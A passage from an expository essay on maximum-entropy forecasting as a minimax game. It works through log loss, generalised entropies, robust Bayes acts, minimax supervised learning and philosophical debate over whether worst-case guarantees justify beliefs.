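$$H(P) \;\le\; E_P[-\log p^*(X)] = H(P^*).$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve if she knows $P$. She could announce $p^*$, so this loss cannot exceed the expected loss of $p^*$ under $P$. The equality follows from the equaliser property.

The last step is to show that $p^*$ has the best guarantee. For any rival forecast $q$,

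$$\max_{P\in\Gamma} E_P[-\log q(X)] \;\ge\; E_{P^*}[-\log q(X)] \;\ge\; H(P^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $P^*$ is one of the distributions Nature may choose, so Nature's worst choice is at least as bad for the forecaster. The second is the information inequality, which says that no forecast has a lower expected loss than $p^*$ when outcomes follow $P^*$. Every forecast therefore has a worst-case expected loss of at least $H(P^*)$, and the expected loss of $p^*$ never exceeds $H(P^*)$, whichever distribution Nature chooses. The second inequality is strict unless $q$ equals $p^*$, so the safest forecast is unique.

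The inspector example used the same test, which requires an equaliser that is also a Bayes act for some distribution Nature is allowed to choose. Under log loss, the Bayes act is that distribution itself. Other losses require other measures of entropy.

### Jaynes's die

For a mean of 4.5, the maximum-entropy forecast gives faces 1 to 6 the probabilities 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The loss is 2.912 nats when a 1 comes up and falls by 0.371 with each extra spot, to 1.057 for a 6. The expected loss is 1.614 nats for every die in Γ. For example, the die that shows only 3 and 6, equally often, gives losses of 2.170 and 1.057, which average 1.614.

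The table compares this forecast with two others. The uniform forecast gives each face one sixth. The "bold" forecast gives a 6 a probability of one half and every other face one tenth, and it too has a mean of 4.5.

| Die chosen by Nature | Expected loss: maximum entropy | Expected loss: uniform | Expected loss: bold | Entropy of the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum-entropy die | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.743 | 1.614 |
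| 4 and 5, equally often | 1.614 | 1.792 | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| 3 and 6, equally often | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.498 | 0.693 |
| 1 on 30%, 6 on 70% | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.176 | 0.611 |

The uniform forecast is also an equaliser, but its constant loss is higher. It is a Bayes act only for the fair die, which Nature can't choose because its mean is 3.5. Constant loss alone doesn't make a forecast safe, which is why the proof needed $P^*$ to be in Γ. The bold forecast has a lower expected loss than the maximum-entropy one on the last two dice, where sixes are common, but its expected loss is 2.303 on any die that never shows a 6.

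The last column gives the expected loss of a forecaster who knows which die she faces. On the 3-and-6 die she would lose 0.693, so 0.920 of the maximum-entropy forecaster's 1.614 comes from not knowing. This excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the forecast from the true distribution, written $D(P\|P^*)$. For every die in Γ,

$$H(P) + D(P\|P^*) = H(P^*).$$

A die with low entropy would be easy to predict if the forecaster knew its probabilities, but those probabilities are correspondingly far from her forecast. The two effects cancel, so her expected loss is the same whichever die nature chooses, and nature gains nothing by switching.

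For a Kelly gambler at the die lottery, the same guarantee is a rate of capital growth. If she spreads her capital evenly, she gets back what she staked in every round. If she bets in the maximum-entropy proportions, her capital grows at a rate of $1.792 - 1.614 = 0.178$ nats per round, or 19.5 per cent, on every die in Γ. On the 3-and-6 die, a 3 multiplies her capital by 0.685 and a 6 multiplies it by 2.085, so she gains 43 per cent over two rounds with one of each. With the bold proportions, she would lose 40 per cent of her capital in every round on the 4-and-5 die.

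The log loss is a linear function of the number of spots, so the gambler's capital after any series of tosses depends only on the number of tosses and the total number of spots. Ten tosses totalling 45 spots multiply the capital by 5.9, regardless of which faces came up, their order, or whether any fixed distribution produced them. Grünwald remarks that a form of his analysis holds without assuming a true distribution, and this is an example. The equal payouts do matter, because with unequal odds Nature can also favour the faces that pay badly. The safest bets then maximise a version of entropy weighted by the odds.

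The guarantee depends on the mean, which the proof takes as given. If the die's true mean is $m$, the maximum-entropy forecast has an expected loss of $3.283 - 0.371m$. On a fair die that is 1.985, worse than the uniform forecast, but the maximum-entropy forecast does better than the uniform one as long as the true mean is above about 4.02. If the forecaster knows only that the mean is *at least* 4.5, her safest forecast doesn't change, because higher means only reduce its loss. It is then no longer an equaliser, just as ice cream was not one for the stallholder whose forecasts ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. None of this settles whether she has a reason to believe that 6 has a probability of 0.347.

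### Two coins

The set in Jaynes's problem is convex, because an average of two distributions with a mean of 4.5 also has a mean of 4.5. If a set is not convex, its maximum-entropy distribution can be a dangerous forecast.

Suppose Nature has only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that does so with probability 0.1. Both have an entropy of 0.469 bits, the maximum in the set, so Jaynes's principle doesn't favor either. A forecaster who copies the first coin has an expected loss of 0.469 bits if Nature uses it and 3.005 bits if Nature uses the other. Forecasting one half for each side loses exactly 1 bit whatever happens. No forecast has a better guarantee, because the average of any forecast's expected losses under the two coins equals its expected loss under a fair coin, which is at least 1 bit, so at least one of the two must be 1 bit or more. The forecaster therefore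 loses 0.469 bits in expectation if Nature moves first and 1 bit if the forecaster does.

Convexifying the set means adding every average of the two coins, which gives all coins with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. As with the stallholder's two weather forecasters, this doesn't change the guarantee. But it raises the maximum entropy, because an average of two distributions is usually more uncertain than either of them. The enlarged set contains the fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the gap closes.

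So convexifying corrects the entropy calculation without making the forecaster's problem harder. Because the guarantee doesn't change, the original set already gives the right value exactly when adding the averages doesn't raise its maximum entropy. Topsøe mentions a more extreme failure, the set of distributions that each make one outcome certain. If a die always shows the same face but nobody knows which, every candidate distribution has zero entropy, but the safest forecast is uniform and has a loss of 1.792 nats.

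The averages must be taken over joint distributions of everything the forecaster will predict. If Nature picks one of the two coins and tosses it twice, the safest forecast for the pair of tosses gives probability 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed result. Its expected loss is 1.68 bits. A forecaster who averaged the distributions for a single toss, and then announced one half both times, would lose 2 bits. She would be guarding against a fair coin tossed twice, which is not an average of the two cases Nature can choose. Under the safest forecast, the probability of heads on the second toss rises from one half to 0.82 if the first toss is heads.

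### Why the safest forecast belongs to the set

In the proof, the forecaster may announce any distribution, including ones she knows to be false, but her safest choice is still a member of Γ. Grünwald and Dawid stress that this follows from the analysis and is not a restriction they imposed.

The reason is a property of log loss that Imre Csiszár proved in 1975 and that Grünwald and Dawid compare to Pythagoras's theorem. Take a forecast $q$ that gives every outcome some probability but lies outside a closed, convex Γ. Let $P'$ be the member of Γ with the smallest divergence $D(P'\|q)$. Then for every $P$ in Γ,

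$$D(P\|q) \;\ge\; D(P\|P') + D(P'\|q).$$

Divergence is the expected loss from not knowing the distribution, so switching from $q$ to $P'$ reduces expected loss by at least $D(P'\|q)$ whichever member of Γ is true. In the die example, the member nearest to the uniform forecast is the maximum-entropy distribution, and the reduction is 0.178 nats for every die in the set. A forecaster who stays outside Γ therefore gives up a sure improvement, even if she doesn't care about the worst case. In the two-coin example, a forecast of one half is outside the original set but inside the convexified one.

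If Γ is not closed, it may have no maximum-entropy distribution. Suppose the forecaster knows that the mean of the die is strictly greater than 4.5. For any distribution in Γ, there is another with a mean closer to 4.5 and higher entropy. Topsøe proved that for any convex set whose entropies have a finite upper limit, the observer still has a unique best code, and that limit is the value of the game. Here, the best code is the one for the maximum-entropy distribution with a mean of exactly 4.5, which Nature can approach but not choose.

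With infinitely many outcomes, Γ can lack a maximum-entropy distribution even when the mean is known exactly. Topsøe describes an example from Ingarden and Urbanik in which the energies of the states rise slowly and the observer knows the mean energy. Up to a critical mean of about 2.99, the maximum-entropy distribution exists and has exponential form. Above it, Nature can account for the extra energy by putting a tiny probability on states far down the list, and it can always do slightly better by choosing states further down. The observer's safest code is then the code for a distribution with a mean energy of about 2.99, which is lower than the mean she knows to be true.

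## How does the answer change with the loss that matters?

Log loss suits someone who compresses messages or reinvests winnings. A doctor who must name one illness is either right or wrong, and an engineer who estimates a load cares how far off the estimate is. Grünwald and Dawid prove that the link between high entropy and safe action also holds for losses like these, provided the measure of entropy changes with the loss. By their own account, the game and the general definition of entropy were both already known, and their main contribution was to combine them.

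### An entropy for every decision

Write $L(P,a)$ for the expected loss of act $a$ when outcomes follow the distribution $P$. The *generalised entropy* of $P$ is

$$H(P) = \inf_a L(P,a).$$

The infimum, "inf", is the smallest value where one exists, and otherwise the limit that the acts can approach. Generalised entropy is therefore the expected loss that someone still faces when they know $P$ and respond as well as possible. It measures how hard a particular decision is under $P$. In the stallholder's problem, it is the smaller of $4p$ and $3-2p$, where $p$ is the chance of rain.

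Under log loss, $H$ is Shannon's entropy. A gentler way to mark forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster who announced $q$ loses $1 - 2q(x) + \sum_j q(j)^2$ when outcome $x$ occurs. This is the squared distance between her forecast and the forecast that gave $x$ a probability of 1, and it never exceeds 2. Its average under $P$ is

$$\sum_j \big(q(j)-p(j)\big)^2 + 1 - \sum_j p(j)^2,$$

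so her best forecast is $P$ itself, and the entropy is the part that remains, $1-\sum_j p(j)^2$. With *zero-one loss*, she names a single outcome and loses 1 if she is wrong. With squared error, the outcome is a number and she loses the square of her error. The table gives the entropy for each loss, with values for a fair coin and for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

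| Loss | Best act under $P$ | Entropy of $P$ | Fair coin | 90% coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Announce $P$ | $-\sum p(x)\log p(x)$ | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
| Brier score | Announce $P$ | $1-\sum p(x)^2$ | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Zero-one loss | Name the likeliest outcome | $1-\max p(x)$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Squared error | Report the mean | Variance of $P$ | 0.25 | 0.09 |

All these functions are concave because the expected loss of any fixed act is linear in $P$, and the lower edge of a collection of straight lines can only bend downwards. A mixture of two distributions therefore has at least the average of their entropies.

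Grünwald and Dawid also show how to work in reverse and construct a decision problem from a concave function. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and $H$ is a smooth concave function of the distribution. If a forecaster announces $q$, take the plane tangent to $H$ at $q$. When $x$ occurs, her loss is the plane's height at the distribution that makes $x$ certain. Her expected loss under $P$ is then the plane's height at $P$. The plane lies on or above $H$ everywhere, so she does best by announcing $P$, and her expected loss is $H(P)$. Choosing an entropy other than Shannon's therefore also means choosing a different loss.

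### One saddle point, two answers

Their central theorem starts from a saddle point of the game in which Nature picks $P$ from the credal set Γ and the decision maker picks an act, possibly a randomised one. Call the pair $(P^*,a^*)$ and its expected loss $H^*$, which must be finite. Since neither player gains by departing alone,

$$L(P,a^*) \;\le\; H^* \;\le\; L(P^*,a)$$

for every $P$ in Γ and every act $a$.

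The right-hand inequality makes $a^*$ a Bayes act against $P^*$, so $H(P^*) = H^*$. For any other $P$ in Γ, someone who knew $P$ could still use $a^*$, so

$$H(P) \le L(P,a^*) \le H^*.$$

So $P^*$ has the highest generalised entropy in Γ. As in the log-loss proof, Nature could answer any other act with $P^*$, making the expected loss at least $H^*$. The expected loss of $a^*$ never exceeds $H^*$, so $a^*$ is a robust Bayes act.

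The proof assumes that a saddle point exists, but it doesn't use logarithms or require Γ to be convex. For log loss with a known mean, we got the saddle point from the exponential form. In general, we need a separate argument that one exists.

The conditions that give the game a value (finitely many outcomes, a bounded loss and a closed, convex Γ) also ensure that some distribution in Γ attains the maximum entropy, but a robust Bayes act may still not exist. Suppose a trader must put down a deposit of any amount above zero and loses it whatever happens. The value of that game is zero, but no permitted deposit achieves it. To exclude such cases, Grünwald and Dawid list each act's loss under every outcome and require that the set of all such lists, including those of randomised acts, be closed. A robust Bayes act then exists for any convex Γ, and it is a Bayes act against a maximum-entropy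 distribution in Γ or on its boundary. The set is always closed when there are finitely many acts.

We can therefore first maximise the entropy over Γ and then look for a safe act among the Bayes acts against the maximiser. The first step replaces a minimum over worst cases with a single maximisation, which can be much easier to compute.

More can go wrong when losses are unbounded or there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone knows only the mean of a quantity that could be any real number, and faces squared error. Nature can make the variance arbitrarily large, so no estimate has a finite bound on its expected loss. Nature may also have no best choice, as in the example with energy levels, and this can happen even with a bounded loss. One of the general theorems therefore requires Γ to be *tight*: for any ε > 0, a single bounded region must contain all but at most ε of the probability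 under every distribution in Γ. That theorem also requires Γ to be closed in a suitable sense and the loss to meet a continuity condition.

A stranger problem arises when a forecaster announces a density, a curve whose area gives probabilities, and her loss is minus the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. If she knows only that the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the maximum-entropy distribution is the standard normal, and announcing the usual bell curve minimises her worst-case expected loss. Suppose she halves the height of the curve at exactly +1 and −1. No area changes, and a normally distributed quantity hits either point with probability zero, so the altered curve is still a Bayes act against the normal distribution. But Γ, the set of distributions with that mean and variance, also contains a fair coin toss between +1 and −1, and on that toss the altered curve increases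 her loss by $\log 2$. The two curves describe the same distribution but have different worst-case expected losses. The paper's general existence theorems don't cover this example, but the equaliser argument works for the unaltered curve because its logarithm is a linear function of the outcome and its square, whose averages are known.

### Win, draw or lose

Grünwald and Dawid work through a case with the outcomes −1, 0 and 1 and a known mean. These could be a football team's defeats, draws and wins, with an average of 0.25 per match. If the team wins with probability $p$, it must lose with probability $p - 0.25$ and draw with probability $1.25 - 2p$. Nothing else is known about the team, so $p$ could be anything from 0.25, where it never loses and draws 75 per cent of its matches, to 0.625, where it never draws and loses 37.5 per cent.

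To find an equaliser under the Brier score, a forecaster must make her loss linear in the outcome $x$, as under log loss. With the Brier score, this makes her probabilities linear in $x$ too. The only linear probabilities that sum to 1 and give $x$ a mean of 0.25 are $q(x) = \frac13 + 0.125x$. Under log loss, the probabilities instead rise by a constant factor $r$ from each outcome to the next. The known mean requires $3r^2 - r - 5 = 0$, so $r$ is about 1.468.

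A pundit who must name one result faces zero-one loss. If she knew the distribution, she would name the most likely result, so Nature chooses $p$ to make the highest of the three probabilities as low as possible. This happens at $p = 5/12$, where wins and draws are equally likely ($p = 1.25 - 2p$). Raising $p$ makes wins more likely and lowering it makes draws more likely, so either change would increase the highest probability.

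The pundit has to choose without knowing $p$. If she says "draw" with probability $a$ and "win" otherwise, she is right with probability

$$a(1.25-2p) + (1-a)p = 1.25a + (1-3a)p.$$

When $a = 1/3$, the unknown $p$ cancels, so she is right with probability 5/12 and wrong with probability 7/12 whichever team in Γ she faces. Under squared error, a forecaster who must report a single number should report 0.25. Nature's best reply is the team that never draws, because it has the largest variance.

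| Loss | Nature's choice: lose, draw, win | Safe act | Guaranteed expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.208, 0.333, 0.458 | Announce the same probabilities | 0.635 |
| Log loss | 0.216, 0.318, 0.466 | Announce the same probabilities | 1.051 nats |
| Zero-one loss | 0.167, 0.417, 0.417 | Say "draw" 1/3 of the time, "win" 2/3 | 0.583 |
| Squared error | 0.375, 0, 0.625 | Report 0.25 | 0.938 |

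The first two rows are close. A forecaster who announced the Brier probabilities but was scored by log loss would be guaranteed an expected loss of at most 1.076 nats, not much worse than the best possible. The difference is larger for a stronger team. If the average result is 0.75, the safe forecast gives defeat a probability of 0.038 under log loss and zero under the Brier score, even though such a team could lose as many as one match in eight. A defeat would give the zero forecast a Brier score of 1.625, which is tolerable if defeats are rare enough, but an infinite log loss.

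The pundit does much worse if she uses a distribution meant for another loss. If the average is again 0.25 and she adopts the log-loss probabilities as her opinion, she says "win" before every match and expects to be wrong 53 per cent of the time. If the team is the one that never loses, she is wrong 75 per cent of the time. The log-loss distribution is safe to announce under log loss, but that guarantee does not extend to other decisions based on it.

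### The zero-one trap

Like the stallholder facing even odds, the pundit has many Bayes acts against Nature's choice: "draw", "win" and every mixture of the two. Some of these acts are much safer than others.

| Pundit's plan | Error against Nature's choice | Highest error in Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Always "draw" | 58.3% | 100% |
| Always "win" | 58.3% | 75% |
| Toss a fair coin between them | 58.3% | 68.8% |
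| "Draw" 1/3 of the time, "win" 2/3 | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The theorem guarantees that a safe act is a Bayes act against $P^*$, but other Bayes acts against $P^*$ may be unsafe. This problem doesn't arise under log loss or the Brier score, because each distribution has only one Bayes act. Under zero-one loss, a distribution has several Bayes acts whenever outcomes tie for the highest probability, and Nature has good reason to choose such a distribution, since a clear favourite would make the pundit's task easier.

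To escape the trap, the pundit can look for a mixture of the tied outcomes whose losses lie on a straight line in $x$. Her safe plan meets this condition, since it is wrong with probability 1 after a defeat, 2/3 after a draw and 1/3 after a win. The trap disappears for teams with an average above 0.5. A win is then the most likely result under every distribution in Γ, so Nature cannot arrange a tie, and always saying "win" is safe. For a team that averages 0.75, the error is at most 25 per cent.

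### Other means, and a test for safety

To avoid solving a new game for every possible mean, Grünwald and Dawid fix the loss and the quantity whose mean is known, let the mean vary, and collect Nature's choices into a *generalised exponential family*. For log loss, this gives the ordinary exponential families of statistics, apart from some extreme cases. For the Brier score and the football team, it gives the straight lines $\frac13 + \frac{\tau}{2}x$, where τ is the mean, as long as all three probabilities are positive.

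The families are useful because one search can cover many means. If some member of the family has a Bayes act whose loss has the form $\beta_0 + \beta x$, that act is an equaliser and therefore safe for that member's mean. The slope $\beta$ also measures how much the expected loss changes per unit change in the true mean. For the pundit it is −1/3, so if she prepared for a team average of 0.25 and the true average is 0.15, her error rises from 58.3 to 61.7 per cent.

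Other familiar properties of exponential families carry over only in part. Under log loss, the best-fitting member of an exponential family is, under mild conditions, the one whose mean matches the data's. This rule can fail for the Brier score. Suppose a team loses 90 per cent of its matches and wins the rest, for a mean of −0.8. The family member with that mean gives defeat a probability of 0.8 and a draw 0.2, and its average Brier loss on these results is 0.24. The member that gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a lower average loss, 0.195.

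Csiszár's Pythagorean inequality, which guaranteed an improvement to a log-loss forecaster who moved her forecast into Γ, also has a general version. Let $D(P,a) = L(P,a) - H(P)$ be the regret of act $a$ under $P$, and let $a_0$ be an act with the same expected loss $k$ throughout Γ, such as a uniform forecast. Grünwald and Dawid show that, when entropies in Γ are finite, $(P^*,a^*)$ is a saddle point exactly when

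$$D(P,a^*) + D(P^*,a_0) \le D(P,a_0)$$

for every $P$ in Γ. Substituting $P^*$ for $P$ gives $D(P^*,a^*) \le 0$, and regret is never negative, so $a^*$ must be a Bayes act against $P^*$. Writing out the regrets then makes $k$ and $H(P)$ cancel, leaving $L(P,a^*) \le H(P^*)$, the other half of the definition of a saddle point.

Under the Brier score, regret is squared distance, so the inequality means that the lines from $P^*$ to the uniform distribution and from $P^*$ to any other member of Γ meet at a right angle or wider. When Γ is closed and convex, the safe forecast is therefore the point in Γ nearest to the uniform distribution. For the football team with an average of 0.25, moving from the uniform forecast to that point lowers the expected score by 0.031 under every distribution in Γ.

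The same test works for non-convex sets. If Γ is the surface of a ball and the uniform distribution lies outside the ball, the nearest point on the surface passes the test. If the uniform distribution lies inside the ball, the nearest point fails because some members of Γ lie on the far side of the centre. In that case, the maximum-entropy distribution is not a safe forecast, as with the two coins under log loss.

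### From one outcome to a prediction rule

So far the decision maker has seen nothing before acting. In *supervised learning*, a program learns from labelled examples to predict a label $Y$ from features $X$, as when a bank predicts default from an applicant's records. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, carried the entropy theorem over to this setting. Their *conditional entropy* is the average of the generalised entropies of $Y$ given each value of $X$,

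$$H(Y|X) = \sum_x P(x)\,H(Y|X=x),$$

or the expected loss of someone who knows the joint distribution and sees the features before predicting. Under conditions like those for a single outcome, some rule that is safe against Γ is a Bayes rule for a distribution with the highest conditional entropy in Γ.

The usual way to train a classifier is to restrict the rules it may use, for example to straight-line boundaries, and pick the one that does best on the sample. Farnia and Tse restrict Nature instead and let the learner use any rule. Every distribution in their Γ has the same distribution of features as the sample, and its averages of the products of features and labels must match the sample's, exactly or within a set tolerance. The safe rule is linear regression under squared error and logistic regression under log loss, so the linear form follows from the limits on Nature rather than from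 an assumption about the world. For squared error they must also limit the average square of the label, because otherwise Nature could make the variance infinite. Allowing some tolerance in the averages produces the penalties on large coefficients that statisticians already used in ridge regression and lasso.

Zero-one loss led to a new classifier, the *maximum entropy machine*. Finding the straight-line boundary with the fewest mistakes on a sample is computationally intractable in general, but the minimax problem is convex and can be solved efficiently. As before, a Bayes rule for the maximum-entropy distribution may not be safe, so Farnia and Tse prove two versions of their theorem. In the stronger one, every such rule is safe, but this requires Bayes rules to vary continuously with the distribution, and under zero-one loss they can change abruptly. The machine therefore uses one particular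 random rule. With labels +1 and −1 and a linear score $s$ computed from the features, it predicts +1 with probability $(1+s)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 gives +1 a probability of 75 per cent.

On six standard datasets, the machine had the lowest or joint lowest error on four. It beat the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on five, but on the sixth its error rate was 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the support vector machine. The tests used held-out examples from the same datasets, so they measure ordinary classification accuracy rather than performance against the worst distribution in Γ.

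### From probabilities to matrices

*The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) replaces Nature's probability distribution with a *density matrix*, an object from quantum theory. A density matrix is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The Shannon entropy of that distribution is the *von Neumann entropy* of the matrix.

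Such matrices also arise in machine learning, without any quantum physics. One example is a table of the similarities between every pair of $n$ images, divided by $n$. Before the division, each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. The entropy is zero if all the images are identical and $\ln n$, the highest possible, if every pair has a similarity of zero. Researchers already used this entropy to measure the diversity of a collection.

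In Wu and Farnia's game, Nature picks a density matrix ρ from Γ, the decision maker announces a density matrix σ, and the loss is $-\mathrm{Tr}(\rho\log\sigma)$, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If both matrices are diagonal, this is ordinary expected log loss. Wu and Farnia prove that a saddle point exists whenever both players choose from compact, convex sets and the loss is continuous, linear in Nature's choice apart from a constant, and convex in the decision maker's. They require every eigenvalue to be above some small positive number to keep the logarithm finite. The equaliser argument also applies to this game. If Γ fixes $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho A_j)$ for some matrices $A_j$, and the logarithm of a matrix in Γ is a weighted sum of the $A_j$ and the identity matrix, then announcing that matrix gives the same loss for every ρ in Γ.

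They apply the principle to a similarity table with missing entries, choosing the completion with the highest entropy. This fits the game well, because a true table exists and the analyst doesn't know it. They report that, with 90 per cent of the off-diagonal entries hidden, a program could still use the completed tables to sort animal faces and handwritten digits into meaningful groups.

Their other application combines the similarity tables of four pretrained image models, using the weights that maximise the entropy of the mixture. A simple classifier trained on the combination reached 85.1 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet collection, against 81.8 per cent for the best individual model, and it also beat every individual model on three other collections. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of maximising entropy from that of using four models. The game also fits this problem less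 naturally, because the analyst knows all four tables and chooses the weights herself, so Nature has nothing to choose. Finally, the minimax guarantee is for the quantum version of log loss, not for the classification accuracy reported in the results.

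## Does a worst-case guarantee give a reason to believe the distribution?

For a die with a mean of 4.5, the safest forecast under log loss assigns a probability of 0.347 to a 6. Believing that number, rather than just announcing it, means also using it to price other bets and revising it after learning something new. Grünwald and Dawid do not recommend treating the forecast as a belief in this sense. They point out that minimax methods have problems and that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The same conflict arises with their generalised entropies, and one referee told them that instead of resolving it they had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

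Several philosophers argue that when the evidence allows more than one set of beliefs, the rational set is the one with the best worst-case guarantee.

### Accuracy in the worst case

Suppose a ball drawn from a bag will be red, blue or green, and an observer knows nothing else about it. Under the *principle of indifference*, she should give each colour a probability of one third. Richard Pettigrew defended this answer without appealing to money or action. He judges degrees of belief, or *credences*, by their accuracy, and measures their inaccuracy with a number that depends only on the credences and the truth. He favours the Brier score as the measure.

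Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, restates the argument, which needs two assumptions about the measure. Relabelling the possibilities must leave the score unchanged, and any other credences must be more inaccurate than equal credences in at least one possibility. The Brier score meets both conditions. Equal credences score $1-\frac23+\frac13=\frac23$ whichever colour appears. For any other credences that add up to 1, some colour has a credence below one third and the squares add up to more than one third, so the score is above 2/3 if that colour appears.

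The last premise is minimax, the rule that someone with no evidence should minimise her worst-case inaccuracy. Without it, the argument doesn't reach equal credences. Take credences of 0.6 in red, 0.3 in blue and 0.1 in green. Their inaccuracy is 0.26 if the ball is red, 0.86 if it is blue and 1.26 if it is green. Equal credences are better if the ball is blue or green but worse if it is red, and no other credences are better in all three cases. So someone who rules out only credences that others beat in every case can keep the uneven ones. Someone who cared only about the *best* case would be certain of one colour, because her inaccuracy would be zero if she were right. The argument therefore derives an opinion about the ball from an attitude to risk.

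Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that credences this cautious make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose the observer will see ten draws, each red or blue, and gives all 1,024 possible sequences the same credence. After nine reds, two sequences remain, one ending in red and the other in blue, and she still considers them equally likely. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, no longer requires anyone to start from equal credences, but he still permits it, and therefore also permits the inability to learn that results.

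### Log loss as a default

*Objective Bayesians* think that evidence should constrain a person's beliefs much more than the laws of probability do. Landes and Williamson (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, use worst-case loss to derive three requirements that objective Bayesians usually defend separately. The requirements are that beliefs should be probabilities, agree with what the evidence shows about physical chances, and be no more extreme than the evidence demands.

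The argument is about a person who doesn't yet know which decisions her beliefs will guide. What should she presume about the loss from believing a true proposition to degree $x$? Landes and Williamson make four assumptions:

- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The less she believes it, the more it costs.
- The loss on a proposition depends only on her belief in that proposition.
- Losses on unrelated propositions add up.

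If she believes two unrelated propositions to degrees $x$ and $y$, she believes that both are true to degree $xy$. The loss $f$ must therefore satisfy

$$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y),$$

and with the other assumptions this leaves only multiples of $-\log x$. Log loss becomes the default. The third assumption excludes the Brier score, which also depends on how she spreads the rest of her belief over the false alternatives.

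An agent's evidence places the true chances somewhere in a convex credal set Γ, and she wants to minimize her worst-case expected loss over Γ. Landes and Williamson do not assume that her beliefs obey the laws of probability. They score her belief in every proposition, "red or blue" as well as "red", and prove that the beliefs that minimize this loss form a probability distribution with the highest entropy of any in Γ or on its boundary.

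This entropy depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each way of dividing up the possibilities, and different weights can select different distributions. In one example with four possibilities, weighting every division equally gives the most likely possibility a probability of 0.533. If the person then adds to her vocabulary an unrelated proposition about which she knows nothing, that probability falls to 0.530. With Shannon's entropy, such additions don't change the probabilities, which is why Landes and Williamson prefer it. They conjecture, but don't prove, that no other suitable weighting has this property.

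The default loss seems the most fragile of these premises. Landes and Williamson defend it only for someone who has no information about the losses she faces. The football pundit in the previous section knew she would be marked right or wrong, and the log-loss distribution was a bad guide for her.

### Practical reasons and evidence

The same proof works if "loss" means inaccuracy instead of harm, so it could support a claim about what is rational to believe in the pursuit of truth. Williamson rejects that reading because it contradicts *evidentialism*, the view that beliefs are epistemically rational exactly when they are compatible with the evidence. He takes every distribution in Γ to be compatible with the evidence, so evidence alone cannot favour the one with the highest entropy. If only the maximum-entropy distribution were compatible, an observer's certainty that the ball was red would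 be incompatible with her evidence even if the ball was red and nothing she knew counted against it, a result Williamson calls perverse.

He does accept that people can have practical reasons for going beyond the evidence. Suppose a cancer patient knows that people with a certain genetic profile have an 80 per cent chance of survival, and that she has a 70 per cent chance of having the profile. She knows nothing about survival without it. Her own chance of survival is then at least $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and at most $0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86$. If confidence helps patients survive, her wish to live gives her a practical reason to believe a figure near 0.86. On Williamson's view, the minimax argument also gives a practical reason, which is to prevent avoidable loss.

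Pettigrew's answer, as Williamson reports it, is that accuracy explains more than evidentialism does, since it accounts both for fitting beliefs to evidence and for gathering more of it. Williamson replies with a story by Hilary Greaves in which ignoring the evidence improves accuracy. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability $1-\frac12 q$, where $q$ is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then one half, and the squared errors add up to 2.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten are sure to come out, and her total squared error is only 1, so she minimises inaccuracy by denying what she sees.

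Williamson argues persuasively for the practical reading, but on that reading the guarantee gives a reason to use the distribution only for purposes for which it is safe.

### Odd and even

The maximum-entropy forecast for the die gives an even number a probability of $0.079+0.165+0.347$, or about 0.59. Knowing the mean does not support that figure, because a die with a mean of 4.5 could always land even or always land odd. It is always even if it shows 2 with probability 3/8 and 6 with probability 5/8, and always odd if it shows 3 with probability 1/4 and 5 with probability 3/4.

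Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on an even number. Someone who believes the forecast takes the bet because she expects to win 59 per cent of the time, but she loses every round if the die lands only on 3 or 5. Her expected log loss in forecasting the face is still 1.614 nats, but that guarantee doesn't cover using the distribution to choose a bet.

Grünwald identifies the quantities for which the forecast can be trusted. When Γ consists of all distributions with a known mean, the forecast gives the right expected value for another quantity under every member of Γ if and only if that quantity is a straight-line function of the one whose mean is known. This relationship needs to hold only for outcomes that are possible under at least one member of Γ. For example, a prize of 2 units per spot has an expected value of 9 on every die in the set, as the forecast says it does. The forecast's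 probability of an even number can be wrong, because the outcome alternates between even and odd as the number of spots rises.

Grünwald admits that such correct uses look trivial, since anyone could work out the value of the prize from the mean without maximising entropy. The forecast's own log loss is an exception. It is also a linear function of the number of spots, so a forecaster who believes the distribution will correctly predict how well she will do, even if the distribution is false.

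He ranks the ways of using a maximum-entropy distribution accordingly. Some predictions are correct under every distribution in Γ. Others are only calibrated, meaning right on average within some broader class of cases. A lower grade covers guesses that at least don't depend on an arbitrary description of the problem, and 0.59 for "even" belongs here because the six faces are a natural way to describe a die. The lowest grade is for guesses that do depend on an arbitrary description, which he says people should not make. He later called the idea of trusting a distribution for some predictions and not for others *safe probability*. The same attitude is common in machine learning. "Naive Bayes" classifiers assume that the features of an example are independent given its label, which is usually false. They still often predict labels well, though they could be terrible at predicting one feature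 from another.

This reply explains why the forecast is useful without making it a belief in the ordinary sense. Someone whose credence in "even" is 0.59 should be willing to bet on it at the right price. A cautious user of the forecast would decline the bet, because she knows the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Three colours or two

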